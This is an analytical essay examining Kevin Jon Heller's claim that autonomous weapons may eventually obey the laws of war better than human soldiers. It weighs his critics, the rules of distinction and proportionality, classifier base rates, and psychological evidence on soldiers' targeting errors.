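# Kevin Jon Heller on the Human Soldier as a Benchmark for Autonomous Weapons

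## What did Heller argue, and which debate was he answering?

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argues that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He made the case in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, published in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in December 2023. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners, scholars and many governments want to ban or restrict such weapons, and Heller thinks nearly all of their objections amount to the complaint that the machine is not human.

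Heller responds that critics compare the machine with "a very specific concept" of the human soldier, one who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps negative emotions in check and then acts as he intended. He argues that no such soldier exists. Psychologists have documented for decades how bias, emotion and physical strain distort human decisions, especially under danger and uncertainty. Heller therefore wants the machine compared with soldiers as they are.

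Heller's confidence varies across the paper. In the abstract, he calls the machines' superiority "only a matter of time". In the conclusion, he writes that their advantages do not guarantee they will ever match soldiers, and that it is "difficult to exclude the possibility" that they will do better. A page later, he calls that outcome "highly likely". His view is best tested in the form he gave it by 2025, as a prediction that could turn out wrong.

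That later statement comes from a symposium on the article, which the journal published online in May 2025. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, and Neil Renic, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, deny that critics idealise soldiers and accuse Heller of idealising machines. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* ("AWS" means autonomous weapon systems), Marta Bo, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, disputes the premise of a contest between human and machine, because armies mostly use the two together. Heller answered all three in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

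### The weapons and the law

Autonomous weapons were in use before the debate about them began. Navies have long defended ships with the Phalanx, a gun system that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on its own. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), even classifies mines as autonomous weapons, since a mine also strikes whatever sets off its sensor. Among offensive weapons, it includes certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait over an area until something matches a stored target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle.

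Heller's examples of offensive autonomous weapons are weaker. He cites Russia's Lancet drone, which circles a set area and then engages "a preselected target". If a person has already picked the target, the weapon has not selected it, and the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons expressly excludes systems that only lock on to targets defined beforehand. Heller concedes in a footnote that people normally supervise these missions and that nobody knows whether the Lancet has ever operated fully autonomously.

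International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs how the parties to a conflict fight, regardless of who started it. Two of its rules dominate this debate. The first, distinction, requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A person's protection from attack can change quickly. A civilian loses it while directly participating in hostilities, for instance by stealing weapons for the enemy, and a soldier gains it once *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or incapacity.

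The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is the harm the attacker reasonably expected beforehand. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), the military lawyer Michael Schmitt gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen. That attacker has not broken the rule, provided five deaths was not excessive.

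Heller sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into two kinds. Deontological objections, such as the claim that killing by machine violates human dignity, would hold even if the weapons produced better outcomes, including fewer civilian deaths. Consequentialist objections, such as the claim that machines will kill more civilians because they cannot read people's intentions, rest on expected results. Evidence can refute only the consequentialist objections, which take up most of Heller's article.

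### The debate before 2023

The roboticist Ronald Arkin anticipated much of Heller's thesis in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which argued that robots could behave better in war than soldiers. Arkin gave six reasons in a 2013 article. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire and keep gathering information even at the risk of being destroyed, when a frightened soldier might shoot first. It will have better sensors. It feels no hatred, fear or exhaustion. It does not distort new information to fit preconceptions, and it can combine more sources faster. If it worked in a team with soldiers, it could also report their crimes. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, replied that machines could perhaps tell that something was a human but not much else, that IHL has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that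 common-sense reasoning on a battlefield may be beyond computation.

Human Rights Watch brought the pessimists' case to a wider public in 2012 with *Losing Humanity*. On distinction, the report argued that telling a fighter from a civilian depends on judging intentions, which requires understanding emotional states, and that only a being with emotions can do that. Schmitt replied in a 2013 article. He thought the report had neglected the duty to take precautions in attack, and he pointed out that the law holds both humans and machines to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection.

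Christof Heyns, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, reported on autonomous weapons in April 2013. He wrote that decisions in war often require common sense, a grasp of the larger picture and perhaps compassion. In his view humans, "while they are fallible", might at least possess these qualities, whereas robots "definitely do not". Heyns also allowed that if programmers could make robots comply with international humanitarian law better than humans do, there might be an obligation to use them.

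In his abstract, Heller says that critiques of autonomous weapons "uniformly" assume an idealised soldier. Yet he quotes perhaps the most prominent critic acknowledging the soldier's failings with the words "while they are fallible". Schwarz and Renic say more generally that they know of no criticism that depends on humans in war being even mostly good. In his reply, Heller repeats the charge without documenting it, saying that Schwarz and Renic simply assume war between humans to be humane war, which he calls "anthropo-optimism". The weaker charge that critics have catalogued the machine's defects at length and the soldier's hardly at all still holds, but that omission need not mean they idealise the soldier.

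The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013 and now backed by more than 200 organisations, turned the objections into a demand for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Heller writes that at least seventy states, including the United States and Britain, have heeded its call. That overstates the campaign's success. In the joint statement of October 2022 that he cites, the states stressed the need for "appropriate" human control and judgement, and earlier that year Heller himself had listed both countries among those refusing to support a ban.

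Heller wrote *Beyond the Ban* (2022) with Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military technology and law. Trabucco and Heller observed that "techno-optimists" and "techno-pessimists" both ask whether machines can follow IHL better than soldiers, but study only the machines. They proposed a research programme that would also study soldiers. For each rule of IHL, researchers would identify the mental tasks that compliance requires, assess how well machines and soldiers perform them now and how far each might improve, and then map the situations in which one can be expected to outperform the other.

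One of their two test cases was a real incident in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw people cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the soldiers had been attacked before. To stay within the law, an attacker had to recognise civilian clothing, notice the lack of insignia, tell cutting grass from digging a fighting position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. The soldiers took the earlier attacks as a sign of hostile intent. They assumed the people were men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass, and they mistook the sickles for guns. They killed one person and injured four, aged between six and seventeen.

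The case shows what a comparison would have to examine, but not that a machine would have done better. Trabucco and Heller admit this, calling their analysis "impressionistic". Heller's 2023 article covers the human side much more fully but does not carry out the mapping, so the systematic comparison he and Trabucco had called for was still missing when he predicted its result.

### The comparative standard

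Heller states his test most precisely in the 2025 reply, where he argues that using an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation is permissible only when the weapon can comply with IHL "at least as well as human soldiers". He does not set a fixed level of compliance.

Heller's test applies "in a particular combat situation," so a weapon might pass against aircraft over open sea and fail in a city street. He expects machines to outperform soldiers in some air and naval combat in the near future, but thinks that in close fighting in dense urban areas that day may be decades off and may never come. The state that wants to use the weapon must always prove that it is at least as good as a human soldier in the situation at hand, and may not use it otherwise. A government therefore could not rely on Heller's general optimism to justify a given deployment.

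It is unclear whether a state could meet that burden. Bo asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human ones when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller calls the concern legitimate and points to psychological experiments and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. Those records measure whether soldiers hit what they aim at, but not whether they should have aimed at it, which is the harder part of distinction.

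Heller says that most consequentialist critics accept his standard, citing Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, but there is less agreement than he suggests. The passage he quotes refers to "a competent and conscientious human soldier", which means a good soldier, perhaps a very good one. Evidence that ordinary soldiers blunder under stress does not lower that standard.

The comparison with human soldiers also cannot replace the law's requirements. IHL prohibits a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, no matter how badly the available soldiers might perform. Heller accepts that states must still review every new weapon for legality, so his test is best understood as an addition to the existing requirements.

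### Would the law require the better weapon?

Heller writes that once autonomous weapons meet the standard, their use will be "ethically permissible—and legally required". In a footnote, he bases the legal requirement on Article 57(1) of the First Additional Protocol, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article obliges those conducting military operations to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Heller reasons that it would compel a state to use autonomous weapons instead of soldiers if doing so could minimise civilian casualties.

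Article 57(1) is weak support for that conclusion because it sets out a general duty of care and contains no rule about choosing weapons. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) contains that rule. It requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of means and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. A speaker at a 2021 round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) also listed constant care and the choice of means as separate components of Article 57. In 2022, Trabucco and Heller had based the same duty on Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which supports it better.

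On that basis, the inference holds in a narrower form. In 2013, Schmitt considered the reverse case, in which an autonomous weapon would probably cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled weapon that could do the job equally well without significant risk to its operator. The law then forbids using the autonomous weapon. By the same logic, an attacker must choose an autonomous weapon if it is available and less harmful. Schmitt regards these duties as customary law, which would bind even states outside the treaty, such as the United States.

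The duty extends only to what is "feasible", however, which means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander may therefore hold back a scarce machine for a mission where it matters more. The clause also applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, and they can choose only among the weapons they have, so it does not require a state to build or buy any. A weapon that merely equals soldiers meets Heller's standard, but a duty to minimise harm gives no reason to choose it over them. His main text does not distinguish between equalling soldiers and surpassing them, while his footnote, which refers to minimising casualties, uses only the higher threshold.

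### The steps of the argument

Heller first addresses the deontological objections, which hold that only humans can bring moral judgement to killing, suffer for it, risk their own lives in doing it, or kill with dignity. He replies that the machine makes no decisions and only executes rules that people gave it, and that the same objections would rule out homing torpedoes, artillery and high-altitude bombing. He adds that a ban on these grounds would stand even if it led to more civilian deaths, which he finds unacceptable, though he concedes that he cannot refute someone willing to accept those deaths.

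Heller then turns to results, and in the longest part of the article he answers the claim that IHL requires human understanding. He argues that the law requires much less of it than critics suppose, because many of its rules depend on visible things such as a uniform, and that where the law does require understanding, soldiers are poor at it. He therefore rejects meaningful human control, roughly the demand that a person understand, have time to consider and be able to stop each attack. He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification, in which people choose lawful targets and establish that the weapon is fit for the mission before anyone activates it.

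Heller also responds, more briefly, to the objection that machines lack compassion. He argues that complying with IHL does not require it, and that the anger and stress that come with human emotion do more harm than compassion does good. He answers the objection that nobody will be held responsible for a machine's crimes by arguing that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime either.

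The last objection is that robots will make war easier to start because fewer of a country's own soldiers will die. Heller finds this the most persuasive objection and thinks critics understate it, because voters also turn against wars that kill many foreign civilians, and precise machines would remove that restraint too. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, but he does not claim that this resolves the problem. He closes the article by describing a tragic dilemma in which it is right to make war more humane even though doing so may make it more common.

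## How much human judgment do the laws of war require?

Heller argues that in many cases the principle of distinction requires very little human judgment. He points out that a soldier in uniform is a lawful target even while asleep in a camp far behind the front, and so is a militia member who wears the group's fixed, distinctive sign. The attacker only has to recognise the clothing or the sign. Heller is responding to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which claims that attackers must judge intentions. Human Rights Watch accepts that recognising uniforms and signs is less of a problem for machines.

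*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends a similar view and extends it to equipment. Evenly matched armies spend much of their effort destroying each other's tanks, aircraft and depots, which a weapon can recognise without human judgment, by their shape or the signals they give off. The article grants that an anti-tank weapon might also strike civilian construction vehicles, so a human must still judge where to release it. Whether a commander may use it near a building site, for example, depends on how much harm to expect, which other weapons are available and how much the enemy armour matters.

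Heller concludes that in "most combat situations" the target's intent is irrelevant. He does not count them, and the proportion must vary from war to war. A weapon that recognises uniforms is of little use where fighters dress as civilians, so his claim fits a war between regular armies better than a counterinsurgency.

### Surrender, real and feigned

A uniform alone does not make someone a lawful target, because the wearer may have surrendered. Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol prohibits attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

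In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) gave two reasons why robots might struggle for several decades with the rule against attacking soldiers who surrender, though he thought they could master it in principle. The first was that surrender is hard to perceive. A weapon might find enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm, but it is much harder to tell that a soldier has dropped the firearm, left cover and raised both hands. The second was that surrender depends on context. Its signals vary between countries and between types of unit, so Sparrow argued that recognising surrender means recognising an intention.

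Heller disputes the point about intention. The law protects people who show that they are surrendering, and a soldier who wants to stop fighting but gives no sign of it remains a lawful target. Heller relies on the ICRC's Commentary, which says that soldiers surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by coming out of shelter with a white flag. Aircrews waggle their aircraft's wings, and ships cease fire and lower their flag. Heller infers that recognising surrender is an object-recognition task involving "a limited number of behaviors".

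The Commentary does not support such a firm limit. It describes what soldiers do "in general" and then mentions "another way", which suggests that these are examples, not a complete list. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that soldiers may surrender by saying so. Article 41 requires only that they clearly express an intention to surrender. Soldiers who wave a grey shirt because they have nothing white have probably done so. Their attacker must understand what an unfamiliar gesture means, though not read their minds, so Sparrow's point about context is still partly right.

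Heller cites a claim that existing autonomous weapons can recognise raised hands. But raising one's hands is an action, not an object, and Schwarz and Renic note that software for recognising human actions still has trouble with changes of viewpoint, poor images and bad weather. Even if the claim is true, it does not show how often the weapons would miss the gesture in smoke, at a distance or from a moving drone.

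Some soldiers feign surrender to shoot whoever comes to capture them, which the law forbids as perfidy. Sparrow argued that a machine would have to tell real surrender from pretence. Heller points out that the law does not let an attacker act on mere suspicion. Someone who has clearly signalled surrender stays protected until he does something hostile, such as reaching for his weapon. A machine could notice that movement and, as Arkin had said of robots generally, could risk waiting longer before firing. Heller adds that perfidy would have died out long ago if soldiers could detect it. That shows only that it sometimes works on people, and he admits that there is "no obvious way to compare" people with machines here. The machine's ability to wait is a firmer advantage, as long as the commander is willing to lose the machine.

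Wounded soldiers may give no signal at all. Article 41 protects them once they can no longer defend themselves, but a badly wounded soldier who keeps fighting is still a target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that what an attacker must notice depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look closely, whereas a pilot cannot. Under this rule, an army that replaced the infantryman with a drone that sees less might owe the wounded less. Sparrow rejected that idea in the case of surrender, insisting in a line Heller quotes that "we do not owe surrendered combatants any less" when we send a robot.

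Bo writes that many states admit how hard it is to train a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting. In his 2025 reply, Heller answers her on surrender and direct participation but does not mention the wounded.

### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Heller calls direct participation in hostilities a greater challenge, since a civilian who takes part wears no uniform. Here too he thinks critics exaggerate the role of intention. Under the ICRC's guidance, participation depends on the "objective purpose" of an act, not the state of mind of the person who commits it. Firing at the enemy, marking targets and delivering ammunition to the front line all count as participation.

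But the purpose of an act is not always visible either. Two people may carry identical crates towards the front, one full of ammunition and the other full of bread. An observer has to infer which is which from the context, such as who loaded the crates and who is waiting for them. Heller shows that the law seldom requires an attacker to know people's private motives, but he does not show that an attacker can do without this kind of interpretation. The American soldiers who mistook grass-cutters for insurgents made an error of interpretation, and software can make one too. Bo reports that targeting systems may treat regular changes of phone number, combined with other indicators, as a sign that someone is a combatant.

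Human Rights Watch illustrated the problem with the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation expects a soldier to recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people.

Heller replies that the children's intentions don't matter if their guns are obviously toys. He quotes the lawyer Marco Sassóli, who says that the soldier could not lawfully fire even if the children hated him and wanted to kill him. The attacker only has to tell a toy from a gun, and Heller thinks machines are well equipped to do that.

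He then supposes that the toys look just like real rifles. If the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", software could interpret her words, perhaps better than a foreign soldier who does not speak her language. Heller concedes that the soldier has the advantage if she shouts nothing so clear. A machine might detect that she is afraid, but a soldier would better understand why. He says there is "no question" that a soldier would also be better at recognising the children's behaviour as play.

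Heller takes much of this back by imagining a different soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. To spare them, the recruit must read the mother's expression correctly, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are not taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon before he shoots in self-defence. Heller thinks a serious mistake is now very likely.

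He is probably right about the recruit, but he never considers how a machine would do in the same situation. Noise would also keep a microphone from picking up the mother's words, and anyone would find it harder to recognise fifteen-year-olds with realistic rifles as children at play. Heller has just conceded that machines lack the understanding this situation calls for, so the example of a worse soldier shows at most that both might fail. His earlier point about waiting is a stronger argument. An army willing to lose the machine can program it to hold its fire until somebody shoots, so it does not have to work out whether the boys are playing. That only works if nobody else nearby needs the machine's protection.

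### Weighing civilian harm

To apply the proportionality rule, an attacker has to assess the military advantage of the attack, the incidental harm to civilians, and whether that harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. Heller thinks machines could estimate the harm, since militaries already have methods for doing so that programmers could build into a weapon. But he accepts Schmitt's view that machines are unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future.

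Heller expects judging what is excessive to be particularly difficult for machines, because civilian harm and military advantage often have no common unit. An attacker may have to weigh damage to vital civilian infrastructure against the destruction of one tank with four soldiers inside. The legal scholar Elliot Winter has proposed converting both sides into lives lost and lives saved. Heller objects that this is not always possible and that any conversion already contains value judgments.

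Heller's main reply is that soldiers struggle too. Many military lawyers have doubted whether people can apply such an ambiguous test, and civilians may enter the target area in the fifteen minutes a cruise missile can take to arrive. Heller sees "no reason to believe" that soldiers do any better than machines in complicated environments. This argument relies on a lack of evidence, which a critic could also cite against machines. The exhausted recruit is also the wrong comparison for a planned strike, where a commander usually makes the assessment with help from staff and lawyers.

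Heller is more convincing about cases where the assessment is easy. Missile defence and attacks on submarines endanger few or no civilians. A target as important as Osama bin Laden would justify a great deal of incidental harm. In such cases a person can make the assessment before launching the weapon.

He also argues that precise weapons raise fewer problems of proportionality. His example comes from the short film *Slaughterbots*, in which a drone smaller than a hand fires three grams of explosive into its victim's forehead. Against a military target, he writes, the expected civilian harm would be zero. But precision only limits harm around the target, so it doesn't protect a civilian who is selected as the target. In 2023, Heller predicted that accuracy would eventually give machines a significant advantage on proportionality in close urban combat, but by 2025 he was less confident.

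### More than recognition?

Bo objects that distinction and proportionality require judgments about context and value, and that an algorithm's output is not a judgment. Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of separating the letter of the law from its ethos. They write that he "stacks the odds" in favour of machines by reducing central requirements to little more than object recognition.

Heller argues that the laws of war sort people and things into opposing categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, generally by visible behaviour. He calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks soldiers need it, because people are terrible at reading minds and would break the law far more often if it constantly required them to do so. He complains that his critics never explain why compliance "always" requires human judgment.

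Bo's objection depends only on the claim that complying with the laws of war sometimes requires human judgment, and Heller agrees that it does. His list of pairs also leaves out proportionality, which is a matter of degree and has no visible sign. On distinction, he has the stronger argument for wars between uniformed armies. In other wars, much depends on how often hard cases arise and whether commanders can keep autonomous weapons away from them.

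### Data and tests

Even a weapon that only had to recognise things would need good examples to learn from. Schwarz and Renic warn that developers often train and test autonomous systems on small, artificial or unsuitable datasets. Small differences between that data and the battlefield, or an enemy tampering with the data, can change what the weapon does. Bo adds that a system must also learn whom not to attack. Developers may have too few examples of such people, or examples that represent some groups badly, as with face-recognition software that works better on men and on lighter skin. She also notes that an accuracy rate measured on a sample may not hold in new circumstances.

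Heller takes these criticisms seriously but says they apply equally to soldiers, because no exercise can prepare them for every situation. Machines can train on more situations because they do not need food, sleep or time with their families. Their trainers also do not have to recreate the fear, heat and fatigue that cause soldiers to fail. Since researchers have already reduced bias in AI systems outside the military, Heller expects armies to have more success in improving their weapons than in improving their soldiers.

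Heller is right that no army can expose recruits to a realistic fear of death. But fear is a reason soldiers fail, whereas machines fail when conditions differ from their training data. More hours in the same simulation will not prepare them for an enemy who changes clothes or disguises a tank as a lorry. Every copy of a model also shares its flaws, so a whole fleet may make the same mistake at once.

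Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, doubts that any single score can measure a weapon's reliability. A rifle that works perfectly in a laboratory may jam in the desert, and a marine who clears the sand out will get better results than a novice. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source works as designed when it destroys a civilian transmitter, and the fault lies with whoever launched it there. Wood therefore asks how reliable a weapon is for a given task and user. Heller, too, wants to judge weapons situation by situation. But Wood would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than comparing the machine directly with the soldier. This brings him close to Bo.

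### What a figure of 95% means

In 2023 Heller supported his confidence in machine recognition with figures from two companies. A Malong Technologies system sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, and Patriot One's PatScan could recognise certain types of weapon with "nearly 95% certainty". Schwarz and Renic traced the PatScan figure to a promotional video for a product for detecting concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. "Certainty" may also refer to the confidence score that software attaches to an identification, which is different from how often its identifications are correct.

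Even if a classifier really were 95% accurate, half the people it flagged as combatants could be civilians. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about each group. On average, it would correctly flag 47.5 combatants and wrongly flag 5% of the 950 civilians, which is also 47.5 people. A program that never flagged anybody would also be 95% accurate here, because 95% of the people are civilians.

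The result depends heavily on the proportion of combatants in the crowd. If 500 of the 1,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would flag 475 combatants and only 25 civilians. For 95% of the people it flagged in the original crowd to be combatants, it could mistake no more than one civilian in 380 for a combatant. So a commander needs to know the error rate for each group and roughly how many people belong to each. The same arithmetic applies to a soldier with the same error rates, and Heller lists the neglect of such base rates among soldiers' failings. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and states have not agreed on an answer. In the original crowd, a classifier with 95% accuracy has that error rate among the people it flags.

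Schwarz and Renic conclude that Heller compares the human soldier with an ideal machine. That criticism is fair for the 2023 article's treatment of recognition, where he examines soldiers' errors closely but accepts company figures for machines on trust. He is more candid about the machine's limits when discussing realistic toys and excessive harm, and his comparative standard does not require a perfect weapon. In his 2025 reply, Heller agreed that company claims deserve "a large grain of salt" and that machines may not be better at recognition yet. He now called it possible, but not certain, that they would eventually do better than soldiers in many situations.

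Heller may, however, have conceded too much to his critics on one point. In 2023 he wrote that a machine with common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can, and that this was "decades away" if it ever came. He cited a 2017 study by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, but in the passage he quotes they gave no timetable and wrote only that such AI did not exist and remained science fiction "for now". General-purpose AI models can now draw many everyday inferences from words and pictures, such as that a mother shouting at children with rifles may be afraid for them. Heller's forecast is no longer a good reason to think that machines cannot do this.

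Drawing that inference when asked is easier than drawing it reliably from a moving drone, in smoke, while people are trying to deceive the machine. Human Rights Watch still denies that autonomous weapons could identify subtle cues in human behaviour. No public test results from 2025 or 2026 appear to settle whether it is right about combat.

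## How reliable are human soldiers and supervisors in combat?

Heller bases his case against the human soldier on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. Type 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while Type 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. A sentry who fires the moment a man reaches under his coat is using Type 1, and a planner who spends an afternoon comparing aerial photographs is using Type 2. Rules of thumb save time but lead to predictable errors, which psychologists call cognitive biases. Citing an article in a medical journal, Heller writes that people make almost 95% of their decisions with Type 1 thinking. He thinks soldiers in combat probably rely on it even more.

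### The experiments

Several of the studies he cites test whether people see weapons that are not there. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues had people play a video game that showed photographs of Black and white men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. Players had less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". With the strictest limit, 0.63 seconds, students wrongly shot 3.3 of every 20 unarmed Black men and 2.4 of every 20 unarmed white men. That gap was statistically significant only after the researchers removed six confusing photographs. Players could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but they needed less certainty before they shot a Black man.

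Heller wrongly says that the players were police officers. Three of the four experiments used undergraduates, and the fourth used adults the researchers approached in bus stations, malls and food courts in Denver. The mistake matters because police officers have firearms training, and the same team got a different result when it later tested officers.

Two similar experiments resemble combat more closely. Heller reports that Kevin Fleming and colleagues (2010) showed American military cadets a face and then, briefly, a man holding a gun or a tool. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole (2012) had students hold either a gun or a ball while identifying objects in other people's hands. Those holding a gun were more likely to see guns, which is worrying because soldiers nearly always carry one.

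Other researchers tested people under strain. Heller reports that in a study by Rolf Larsen (2001), 59% of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is unclear how much of this was due to lack of sleep rather than obedience. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) made police officers anxious and confronted them with suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. Wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20%, and the researchers concluded that anxious officers shot about one in five surrendering suspects.

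James Head and colleagues (2017) gave soldiers, nearly all of them good shots, a tiring 49-minute mental task before a shooting test. In an earlier study, a task of the same length had made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target. Heller writes that in Head's study the error rate "more than doubled (33%)". The 33% could be the share of the soldiers' decisions that were wrong or the increase in their errors.

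The study by Bruce Perrin and colleagues (1993) suits his argument best because both the people and the task were military. Trained naval officers judged how threatening approaching aircraft were in six eighteen-minute simulations. They had information about each aircraft's radar emissions, radio replies, speed and altitude, and whether it was following a commercial route. The order in which the evidence arrived strongly affected their judgments. They also paid too little attention to how reliable their sources were, and mostly remembered evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

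### From the laboratory to the battlefield

These experiments are good evidence that fear, exhaustion and prejudice make people more likely to shoot the wrong person, but poor evidence of how often soldiers do so in combat. In Correll and colleagues' game, half the men were armed. Players lost 40 points for sparing an armed man but only 20 for shooting an unarmed one, so the scoring encouraged them to shoot. When students had 0.85 seconds instead of 0.63, they made mistakes in only about 4% of trials. A soldier at a checkpoint may have longer than that, as well as a comrade to consult and orders to hold fire. He may also be afraid of dying, which no laboratory can reproduce, so his error rate could be higher or lower than the students'.

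Bo is right that human targeting has no clear benchmark. Heller grants that psychologists cannot recreate combat, since they "are not permitted to kill their test subjects". The shooting records he also relies on measure only aim. In an Army study of 2,000 soldiers in simulated combat, a quarter failed to hit 23 of 40 targets, the minimum for qualifying. New York police officers who returned fire between 1998 and 2006 hit their target with 18% of their shots. These figures matter because stray bullets kill civilians, but they include no machine results for comparison.

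### Mistakes in real wars

Heller also cites estimates by Gregory McNeal, who attributed 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification, and Larry Lewis, who attributed 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. In his 2025 reply, Heller treats such figures as evidence that people are bad at telling targets from civilians. But the figures show only how much of the harm came from misidentification. If soldiers misidentified one target in ten thousand and hardly ever made any other mistake, misidentification would still account for most of the deaths. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often soldiers identified people correctly.

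Individual disasters show more about the causes of human error. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Heller explains that the military expected a suicide bomber in a car of that make and model at that location, and the drone's operators disregarded signs that they had the wrong car, such as people moving around unexpectedly in the compound.

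In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. Heller relies on the lawyer Peter Margulies, who writes that the attackers assumed the hospital was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation, because a Taliban base nearby had similar ones. Margulies calls this confirmation bias. Heller adds that the attackers also failed to consider base rates, since arches are common in the region and so did not show that the building was a Taliban base.

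Heller uses one case to illustrate two biases. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. He first presents this as confirmation bias, because the captain suspected that the aircraft was hostile and disregarded the possibility that it was civilian, although crew members considered it more than once. Later he presents it as undertrust, meaning unjustified distrust of a machine, because the operators ignored information from the ship's Aegis combat system that the aircraft was climbing, not descending.

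The two explanations are compatible, since a crew that believes it is under attack may well disregard contrary instrument readings. But they call for different remedies. If the crew distrusted the machine, it should have relied on it more, whereas if the captain made up his mind too early, he needed someone to argue the other side. The case favours machines in one respect, because Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing. It does not show that an autonomous ship would have held its fire, since a climbing aircraft can still be hostile.

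Such disasters are also hard to blame on people alone, because in Kabul and aboard the *Vincennes*, people were interpreting what machines showed them. Bo quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that user errors and errors in equipment, data and communication "compound each other".

### Can training help?

Heller considers it almost impossible to rid soldiers of bias, particularly in combat. A review for the US Army found that techniques such as considering whether the opposite might be true take time soldiers may not have. Canadian defence researchers concluded that warning people about biases does not reliably help and that feedback probably does little either. Telling people to suppress their emotions can make those emotions stronger. Holding people accountable for their decisions helps somewhat but does not remove bias.

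Schwarz and Renic object that Heller "pathologizes the human agent in war as not merely flawed, but irredeemably so". He answers that he is only reporting the work of dozens of psychologists, and that his critics offer no evidence that soldiers can improve. He is right that they offer none, but such evidence exists. Some of it comes from the research team whose students he mistook for police.

Correll, Park and colleagues, in *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), gave the shooting game to 237 police officers and 127 civilians. Both groups took longer to respond correctly to unarmed Black men than to unarmed white men, and the officers' reaction times were as biased as the civilians'. But the officers were better at spotting guns, and their decisions to shoot showed little or no racial bias, whereas the civilians needed less certainty to shoot a Black man than a white man. The officers who had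 trained most in mock building searches, against actors firing harmless ammunition, were somewhat better at telling armed men from unarmed ones. More training in classrooms, on firing ranges or with videos was not associated with better results.

Officers may differ from civilians in ways other than training, so the team also had 58 students play the game twice in one day. The bias in their decisions disappeared in the second round, was back when they returned two days later, and disappeared again in that day's second round. The effect of fifteen minutes of practice evidently does not last, though police recruits in Denver get about 72 hours of weapons training. Later research on police is inconsistent. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* lists studies that found bias against Black or Arab men, studies that found none, and work that found a bias in favour of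 Black men.

Good decisions may also depend on knowing where to look, a skill that people can practise. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of fifteen eye-tracking studies, found that officers who decide correctly direct their gaze efficiently. In one of the studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect had increasingly fixed their eyes on the object in his hand.

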